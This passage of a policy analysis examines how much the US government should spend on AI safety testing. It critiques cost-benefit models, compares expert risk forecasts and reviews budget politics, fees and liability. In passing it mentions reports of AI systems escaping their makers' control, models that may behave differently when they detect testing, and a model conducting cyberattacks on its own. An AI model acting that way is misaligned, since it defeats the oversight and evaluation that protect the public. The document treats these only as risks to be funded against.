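Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best level would fall to zero if either the risk were 0.1% or spending were five times less effective.

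Fewer than 2% of the runs produced a spending level between zero and 1% of GDP, because the model assumes that the first million dollars is no more productive per dollar than the next billion. Under that assumption, either a very large programme is worthwhile or nothing is, so the model is little help in judging a testing office that costs a few million dollars.

### A problem with the yearly figures

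The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. It lowers the 1% risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even eliminating the risk would be worth only $100,000, which is less than the spending would cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with the cost of a single year. If all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar in the baseline case returns only about 40 cents, so the optimal amount to spend is zero. The risk would have to be above roughly 2.4% to justify any spending, and 10% to justify spending 15.8% of GDP. Optimal spending would also be zero in most of the random runs.

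The short formula needs a smaller correction. It gives 1.8% of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person, but that amount has to cover the whole period. Spread over ten years, it comes to $34 billion a year for the United States. That is about a third of the $100 billion that Jones called "straightforward to justify" in slides from August 2025, but still 3,400 times CAISSI's appropriation.

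### The comparison with Covid

Jones supports his large numbers with an example from 2020. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. In an earlier paper, Jones and two co-authors calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid Covid altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44% of them.

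Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. A bigger problem is that people stayed at home because the disease was already spreading around them, and what people give up during a disaster is a poor guide to what they will pay to prevent one. Congress declined to fund the 2021 pandemic plan even with Covid fresh in mind.

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier also objects that preventing human extinction is a global public good, whereas people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. She doubts that people value the survival of humanity at the sum of what they would pay to save each life.

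She uses asteroid spending to argue that governments undervalue protection from extinction. By her estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion to halve the danger, which implies that it values an American life at only $0.75 million. But she counts an asteroid that could destroy a city as if it would kill the whole American population. With the National Research Council's figure of 91 asteroid deaths a year worldwide, her calculation gives more than $150 million per American life, so asteroid budgets are no evidence for her claim.

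### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley begin with a list of measures and ask whether they are worth the price. They want to show that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on concern for future generations. Many people do not share that concern, and taken literally it could require enormous sacrifices from people alive now, which voters would reject.

For the next hundred years they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is:

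1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% for the next ten years. Each catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, out of a world population of fewer than nine billion. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a road accident.

The AI figure combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that such AI leads to catastrophe. The 50% now looks much too low, and the 20% is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

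| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| President Biden's 2022 pandemic request, funded twice | $176.4 billion |
| Network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance research | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

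Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. They expect the package to lower the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would be worth $646 billion to the United States. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits would exceed its costs even counting only them. It would break even if it cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points, or about 3% of the total risk. Their best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which would return more than $20 per dollar spent under less cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate.

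They support the 0.1 percentage point figure with a thought experiment rather than a model, asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The figure also covers the whole package, of which AI research is about 3%, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test because of its pandemic measures even if its AI programme were ineffective.

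With the same values, spending $10 billion on AI safety research alone over a decade would break even if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the research would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk. That claim is much easier to defend than Jones's, and it would still justify $1 billion a year, a hundred times CAISI's appropriation.

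### How large experts think the risk is

Both calculations depend on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about it. Jones cites Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or permanently and severely disempowers humanity, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Individual answers to one version of the question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

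Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. About 20,000 people received invitations, but some declined, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association. He said in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction.

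The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. They spent months trying to persuade one another, with little success. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For extinction by 2050, which is closer to the period in Jones's model, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%.

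A smaller project recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

The newest forecasts, from May and June 2026, depend on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows their median estimates.

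| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe on this scale would kill between 10% and 100% of humanity. An average person's risk of dying in one by 2050 would therefore be 0.5% to 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 0.1% to 1% if it progresses slowly. Jones's 1% is reasonable if progress is rapid but high if it is slow. Slow progress looks doubtful given how far AI has already advanced.

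The same forecasters also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put it at 70% and experts at 62%. The two groups therefore seem to agree that AI will probably do serious harm, though in the 2022 tournament they disagreed about whether it could kill everyone.

Specialists in AI risk give even higher figures. In a study summarised in *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 specialists judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar scale, so these figures should not be used in Jones's formula. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that experts who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried.

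### Whether governments should use such probabilities

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

No past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI for us to estimate its probability by counting past cases, as insurers do. Astronomers can calculate the danger from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Estimates of AI risk therefore rely on personal judgement, which people usually trust only when the forecaster has a good record.

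Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record doesn't show that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same except that they never go below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

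By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their accuracy on those questions gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

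Critics of the essay accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied that uncertainty works in both directions and asked whether policies should not also help if the risk is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people hold forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI's progress.

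The objection matters less for a modest budget than for restrictions on AI development, which are Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern. They think a government needs reasons for restrictions that the people it restricts could accept, but a modest budget needs much less certainty. At $10 million per life, CAISSI would only have to lower the yearly chance of AI killing every American by one in 40 million to justify the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. Even if the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is right, that reduction is less than a fifth of 1% of the risk.

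The threshold is so low that supporters of almost any programme could claim it qualifies, and nobody could prove them wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny chance decisive. Officials therefore need evidence of what a programme does, such as whether its testers find weaknesses that developers then fix.

### What more money could buy

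Effectiveness is the term in Jones's formula with the least evidence behind it. Surveys at least provide a range for the risk, and wage studies provide one for the value of life, but nothing comparable supports the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of.

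The size of the risk with no safety spending is also hard to estimate. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product.

Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect AI development itself. Slowing it down might be very effective, but it would delay the benefits. In earlier work summarised in his 2025 slides, Jones asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer was 2% or less if extra income matters much less to people as they grow richer. But if AI also halved death rates from other causes, they should accept about 25%. On those assumptions, a delay could cause more deaths than it prevented.

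The supply of researchers limits how much money the field can use. The table shows how many people the budgets in this debate would fund at $1 million per person, compared with McAleese's estimate of about 600 in 2025.

| Yearly budget | Researchers it could employ | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Shulman and Thornley's AI share) | 1,000 | 1.7 times |
| $34 billion (short formula, over ten years) | 34,000 | 57 times |
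| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 310,000 | 517 times |

The field could probably absorb the first budget within a few years by training graduates and recruiting from other parts of computer science. A government that tried to spend $310 billion soon would mostly raise salaries or pay people to relabel their existing work as safety research. The field could absorb more if AI systems could do much of the research, since a government can buy computing power faster than it can train people. But someone would still have to check that work, which would come from the kind of system the research is meant to make safe.

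Other kinds of protection need fewer AI specialists. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan call for heavy investment in resilience. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to be better defended against cyberattacks, and companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. These measures would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. So the best-known critics of extinction forecasts also favour more public spending, although better-defended hospitals would do little against an AI system that its developers could no longer control.

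There is a good argument that AI companies should pay. A company that builds a more capable model keeps much of the profit, while the danger falls on everyone. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh argues in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), that safety research, by contrast, also helps a company's rivals. Competition makes this worse. Gilson reports Jones's view that each laboratory has reason to keep racing, because the others will continue regardless and it may believe it is safer than they are.

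Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would make AI companies bear some of the cost they impose on others, and might slow development slightly. It would not make the research more effective, so the same limits on researchers would apply.

### The formula with a sceptic's inputs

The next table applies Jones's short formula to less favourable numbers. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.05% per decade, and the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% to about 0.016% per decade. An effectiveness of 0.001 means that doubling the budget would reduce the risk by less than a thousandth of its size. The last column shows the total for the whole American population, spread over ten years.

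| Inputs | Effectiveness × risk × value of life | Share of one year's consumption | US spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 0.01 × 1% × 180 | 1.8% | $34 billion |
| Superforecasters' risk | 0.01 × 0.05% × 180 | 0.09% | $1.7 billion |
| The same, with money ten times less effective | 0.001 × 0.05% × 180 | 0.009% | $170 million |
| Sceptical group's risk, less effective money, and $5 million per life | 0.001 × 0.016% × 90 | 0.0014% | $27 million |

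The last figure happens to equal the president's 2027 request for CAISSI and is nearly three times the office's 2026 appropriation. But it would have to cover all American public spending on AI safety, including research grants from other agencies, so someone who accepts every input in the last row could reasonably think the government already spends about enough.

The formula also favours small budgets because it assumes that each 1% increase in spending removes the same share of the risk at any scale, which makes the first few million dollars extremely productive. Jones's full model makes the opposite assumption and gives zero for all three sceptical rows, even before the correction for ten years of cost. The short formula is probably more accurate for a small office, since testers can look for the most obvious dangers first. Neither version is reliable for spending of hundreds of billions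 of dollars.

Both versions also assume that more spending never increases the danger. Some safety research makes AI systems more useful and easier to control, which may encourage companies to build and release powerful models sooner. If that effect were large enough, the effectiveness of such research would be negative, and a higher estimate of the risk would weaken the case for funding it.

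## How the same forces could shape AI safety budgets

Cost-benefit analysis did not set the budgets for countering terrorism, pandemics or asteroids, and it probably will not set the budget for AI safety. Some of the political forces behind those budgets apply to AI with little change, but others work differently because private companies create the danger, pay for much of the research on preventing it, and lobby the officials who might regulate them.

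### Which explanations carry over

Basing each year's budget on the last disadvantages new programmes most, because they start with very little. Baumgartner found that yearly increases in federal spending categories seldom exceed 15%. At 15% a year, CAISSI's $10 million would take over fifteen years to reach the $84 million that IFP thinks it needs.

The office also competes with much larger programmes for a limited sum. The subcommittees that fund AI testing also pay for asteroid searches, the FBI, weather forecasts and the census. The House bill would provide $77.3 billion in total for 2027, $670 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The Senate bill would provide $81.1 billion, about $3 billion more than in 2026. Under either bill, the 2030 census will take a growing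 part of the money.

Members of Congress gain little at home from CAISI, an AI testing office in the Commerce Department. The budget of its parent agency, NIST, rose by $690 million in 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663 million of that increase was for projects that members had chosen, mostly at universities and other outside institutions. The $663 million was 66 times CAISI's appropriation.

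AI has no agreed death toll. Officials can count the victims of a bombing or a pandemic, and the bereaved can campaign, as the families of those killed on September 11, 2001 did. But when criminals use AI to break into a hospital's computers, nobody can be sure that they would have failed without it. AI does have most of the features that Slovic found people dread, since it is new, invisible and hard to control, so fear could grow very quickly after a clear disaster.

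People would probably blame that disaster on a particular company, as they blamed Exxon for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. People who blame a company tend to demand rules for it rather than a larger public budget. Officials may also worry less about a disaster that would be blamed on someone else. And because AI companies already test their own models, a minister can argue that the safety work is being done, even though companies are poor judges of their own products.

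Industry lobbying is more likely to limit CAISSI's powers than its funding, and it does not explain the office's small budget. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. A testing office whose advice companies may ignore costs them little and may reassure their customers. Binding rules would cost them much more, and the large political donations have gone to fights over those rules. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state AI laws, began in 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group on the other side.

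Rivalry with China favours spending that officials can present as part of a contest. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says "America is in a race for Super Intelligence." President Trump's Super Intelligence Force includes the vice president, the treasury secretary and the intelligence director, who leads it, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Even NIST justified its request for more CAISSI money partly by citing the need for American dominance over foreign competitors. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $414 million for 2027 for the bureau that enforces export controls, over forty times CAISSI's current funding.

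### Alarms and money in 2026

In 2026 AI caused several public alarms without a mass-casualty disaster, which makes the year a useful test of whether alarm alone brings money.

| 2026 | Alarm | Money for CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Mythos model can carry out large cyberattacks by itself | The president requests $28 million, in a plan that predates Mythos |
| May to June | Concern about Mythos continues | A House committee approves up to $15 million; another votes to authorize $20 million a year, which supplies no money |
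| September | Reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control | A loan worth about $5 million a year reaches its planned end |
| October to November | AI-aided cyberattacks increase | A stopgap law continues the $10 million rate |
| Early December | AI models find weaknesses in cryptography | No change |

The $28 million is NIST's own figure, and IFP gives $27 million for the same request.

Mythos caught the government unprepared. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an unplanned meeting. Weeks later, the agency that helps protect power grids and other critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. The administration later imposed export controls on Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Transformer attributes that decision to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers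 and several business leaders.

In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins to computer systems in the first sixteen days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). AI probably played a part in many of them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

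When the polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September, 64% already thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Competition with China, the administration's main argument for its AI policy, is therefore not the public's main concern.

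Worry of this kind puts little pressure on a budget. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists voters' top priorities just before the November elections as the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Neither party had much to gain from AI, since 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Many people were also worried about something other than catastrophe. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre near them, with 48% strongly opposed. Someone who wants AI under human control may want stricter laws but have no view on how many testers the government employs.

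By early December, CAISSI had received no publicly visible extra money in response to the alarms. The test is incomplete because Congress has not settled the 2027 budget or had time to react to the cryptography findings. Some money may also have gone elsewhere. The Energy Department's 2027 request would increase the budget line that includes testing AI models for nuclear knowledge, and intelligence agencies do not publish such budget details.

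The slow budget calendar is only part of the explanation. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill after Mythos appeared, yet the bill would give CAISI about half of what the president had requested before Mythos. The same bill set aside $275 million at NIST for projects chosen by members of Congress. The administration could have moved money within NIST without waiting for Congress, but it has announced no such transfer.

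CAISSI also had a plan, since IFP had worked out the cost of each task. But the $100 million proposal, like the 2021 pandemic plan, was part of a larger bill that ran into opposition for other reasons.

A more convincing explanation is that the alarms were unlike the attacks of September 2001. The cyberattacks were spread over many organisations and several months, and the British agency said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind. The government could also respond in ways that cost almost nothing. The president restricted exports, appointed a task force and asked companies to police themselves, none of which required an appropriation. Such measures let officials show they are acting while the testing budget stays the same.

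### How fast AI changes during one budget cycle

A US budget takes about eighteen months from early planning to the first spending. During fiscal 2026, NIST began work on its budget for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. This is the first regular budget that officials could plan from the start knowing what Mythos could do, and it will begin eighteen months after the model appeared.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It expresses length as the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over one budget cycle, that means:

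18 months ÷ 3.6 months = 5 doublings

2⁵ = 32

The best public models reached about 27 hours in November 2026. Thirty-two times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. At the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in early 2025, the increase over eighteen months would be only about sixfold.

The 2027 budget is a real example. When planning for it began, around the spring of 2025, METR's measure was about one hour. It had risen to 27 hours before Congress agreed on the budget, though METR had since switched to harder tasks, so the two numbers are not exactly comparable.

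A 32-fold increase in task length does not necessarily mean a 32-fold increase in danger. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model that can complete longer ones may still be unable to help make a weapon. CAISSI's staff can also use better models to do more of their own work. But the speed of progress casts doubt on IFP's assumption that a test can be used for many years before it needs a major update. If testers have to keep replacing tests that models have mastered, the office will need more permanent engineers than IFP estimated.

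Emergency money can arrive much sooner. Congress passed its first Covid funding law less than two weeks after the White House asked for money, but took more than seven months to pass one for Zika. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about twice in seven months. Emergency funding also begins only after something has gone wrong, and it does not train the people who would spend it.

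### Neglect and a rushed response

AI safety could remain poorly funded until a disaster happens. In that case, CAISSI would get small budget increases, lose experts to companies that pay more, and test fewer of the most important models. Each scare would lead to a task force and a few hearings. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects something like this. He told Transformer that perhaps nothing would happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked", and that Congress might then suddenly want a much stronger office.

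Waiting to fund pandemic preparedness did harm, but societies survived it. If the first great AI disaster were developers losing control of a very capable system, governments might have no later chance to correct the budget. A smaller disaster is more likely to come first. Both superforecasters and experts put the chance of one by 2050 above 60%, so spending will quite probably jump at some point.

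That increase could also fail because most of the money would go to whichever contractors could deliver quickly. Suppose criminals use AI to cut off a region's electricity for a week, and Congress approves $10 billion within a month. Security companies could sell monitoring software, guards for data centres and identity checks for AI users almost at once, but very few people could test whether a model would help someone design a virus, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

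Some of those purchases would help in the next power cut, but they would do little about biological weapons or loss of control of AI, and they would be as hard to cancel as the air marshal program.

Giving government work a new name can attract attention without adding money or skills. When the government created the Space Force, most of its first budget was money that the Air Force had already been spending on space. An early sign that the same could happen with AI came in September, when Trump proposed an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force. He gave few details of its mission, its authority or where it would sit in the government, as Graham reported in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?* (2026).

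### Plans and reserves

The cheapest protection against a badly rushed response is having a plan before the crisis, as there was for homeland security in 2001. An AI plan could list the tests, computing power and staff to fund at several budget levels, with a draft bill for each. IFP's estimate, which has $26 million and $84 million versions, is a good start.

The main objection to planning ahead is that planners may prepare for the wrong disaster, as Britain did when it planned for influenza. Skills that apply to many dangers, such as getting quick access to a new model and finding its weaknesses, are therefore a better basis for a plan than any single scenario. A plan also cannot make Congress act, as Covid showed, but it costs so little that this is a weak reason not to have one.

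A reserve goes further by supplying the money in advance. Project BioShield's reserve was meant to reassure drug companies. CAISSI has few suppliers to reassure, but several years of guaranteed funding would help it persuade experts to leave well-paid jobs. Congress could also have part of the reserve released automatically when testers find that a model has passed an agreed level of danger, which would avoid the eighteen-month wait.

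Reserves tempt legislators who need money for something else, as BioShield's did. Reserves also weaken Congress's yearly control over spending, which matters when the White House has stopped an office from publishing its results. The Commerce Department already has a smaller reserve, the Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which IFP says typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for computers or a burst of testing, but not for permanent staff.

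### Fees on AI companies

Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. In fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million, and fees now supply roughly two-thirds of the agency's money for regulating human drugs. In return, the FDA aims to decide most applications by fixed deadlines. The law requires Congress to keep its own contribution above a minimum, so that fees add to public money instead of replacing it.

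The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, depends on industry even more. Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, apart from certain excluded work. That budget was about $944 million in fiscal 2024. Companies pay over $5 million a year for each operating power reactor, plus hourly fees for reviews of their applications.

Fees on this scale would easily cover AI testing. If companies submitted twenty advanced models a year, IFP's $84 million would come to $4.2 million per model, almost the same as the fee for one drug application. The full $84 million would be about 0.02% of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported in 2025. Fee income would also rise with the testers' workload, since both would grow as companies released more models.

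But a company must submit a drug for review before selling it, and must have a licence to run a reactor. Testing by CAISI is voluntary, so a company that disliked the fee could stop taking part. Fees would therefore require a law making testing compulsory, which the industry would resist far more strongly than the fees themselves.

An agency funded by fees may also become too eager to please the companies that pay them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely than others to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed the data. Critics of nuclear fees had the opposite complaint, that the fees discouraged new designs, and in 2024 Congress lowered the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors. A flat yearly charge based on a company's computing power would reduce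 both problems, because the amount wouldn't depend on whether a model passed, and small developers would pay little.

Fees are the most promising long-term source of money for testing, since they remove most of the competition with the FBI and the census for funding. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. Such donations are a weaker substitute for fees, because companies could choose what to support and stop giving after an unwelcome result.

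### A place in the defence budget

AI testing could draw on existing defence funds, as the Nunn-Lugar programme did at first. IFP's $84 million is less than 0.01% of the $1.07 trillion that the Senate committee recommended for defence in 2027, or about the price of one F-35 fighter. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department. The Energy Department has supercomputers and people with access to nuclear secrets.

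Advocates already appeal to national strength. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) argued that testing and security research would help maintain "the United States' edge" in AI. Asteroid searches similarly benefited from plans to send astronauts to an asteroid, and Dreier concluded that planetary defence would have to keep serving "more prosaic and immediate political needs".

If defence budgets fund AI safety, military goals could displace it. A military department wants to use powerful AI, so its testers might come under pressure to approve systems that commanders want. It would also classify more of the results, leaving companies and other governments less able to learn from them. Safety would also have to compete with weapons for money, as nuclear security has long done with little success. Defence money is better suited to tests that need military secrets, such as those for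 nuclear and biological weapons, than to research on keeping AI under control.

### Targets set in law

The law that required NASA to find 90% of the larger near-Earth asteroids gave advocates a target they could use to embarrass Congress, but for years it brought in almost no money. A target for AI would need its own funding. It would also be much harder to choose, because nobody can count the undiscovered dangers in AI, while astronomers can estimate how many asteroids remain to be found.

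Congress could instead set targets for what the government does. It might require CAISSI to test every leading American model before release, to give access within a week to agencies that protect infrastructure, or to report how many serious weaknesses companies fix within a month. The second target would have exposed the delay over Mythos. These targets measure work rather than reductions in risk, so an office could meet all of them with easy tests. An outside body would have to review the tests every few months, because a target written into law could be out of date before any funding arrived.

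### Rules and liability instead of spending

Governments can also make companies pay for safety directly, as the American rule on hardened cockpit doors did. The draft Great American AI Act would require leading AI companies to use licensed outside auditors, though it would not oblige them to follow the auditors' advice. Rules like this need little public money, so they avoid most of the obstacles in the budget process. But a badly chosen rule can impose large costs on an industry without making anyone safer, and this is more likely with AI because officials know much less about AI models than about cockpit doors.

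Liability lets a company choose its own safety measures but makes it pay if its product does harm. This works best for accidents of moderate size. The damage from a very large accident could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Even pooled insurance might cover little of such a loss. American law requires nuclear reactor owners to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together would provide about $16 billion after an accident, a thousandth of the estimated $16 trillion that Covid cost the United States.

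Compulsory insurance might still help, because insurers would want evidence about a model before they covered it. Courts, insurers and a regulator would all need people who could tell a careless developer from a careful one. Under the draft bill, CAISSI would license the auditors and oversee their work.
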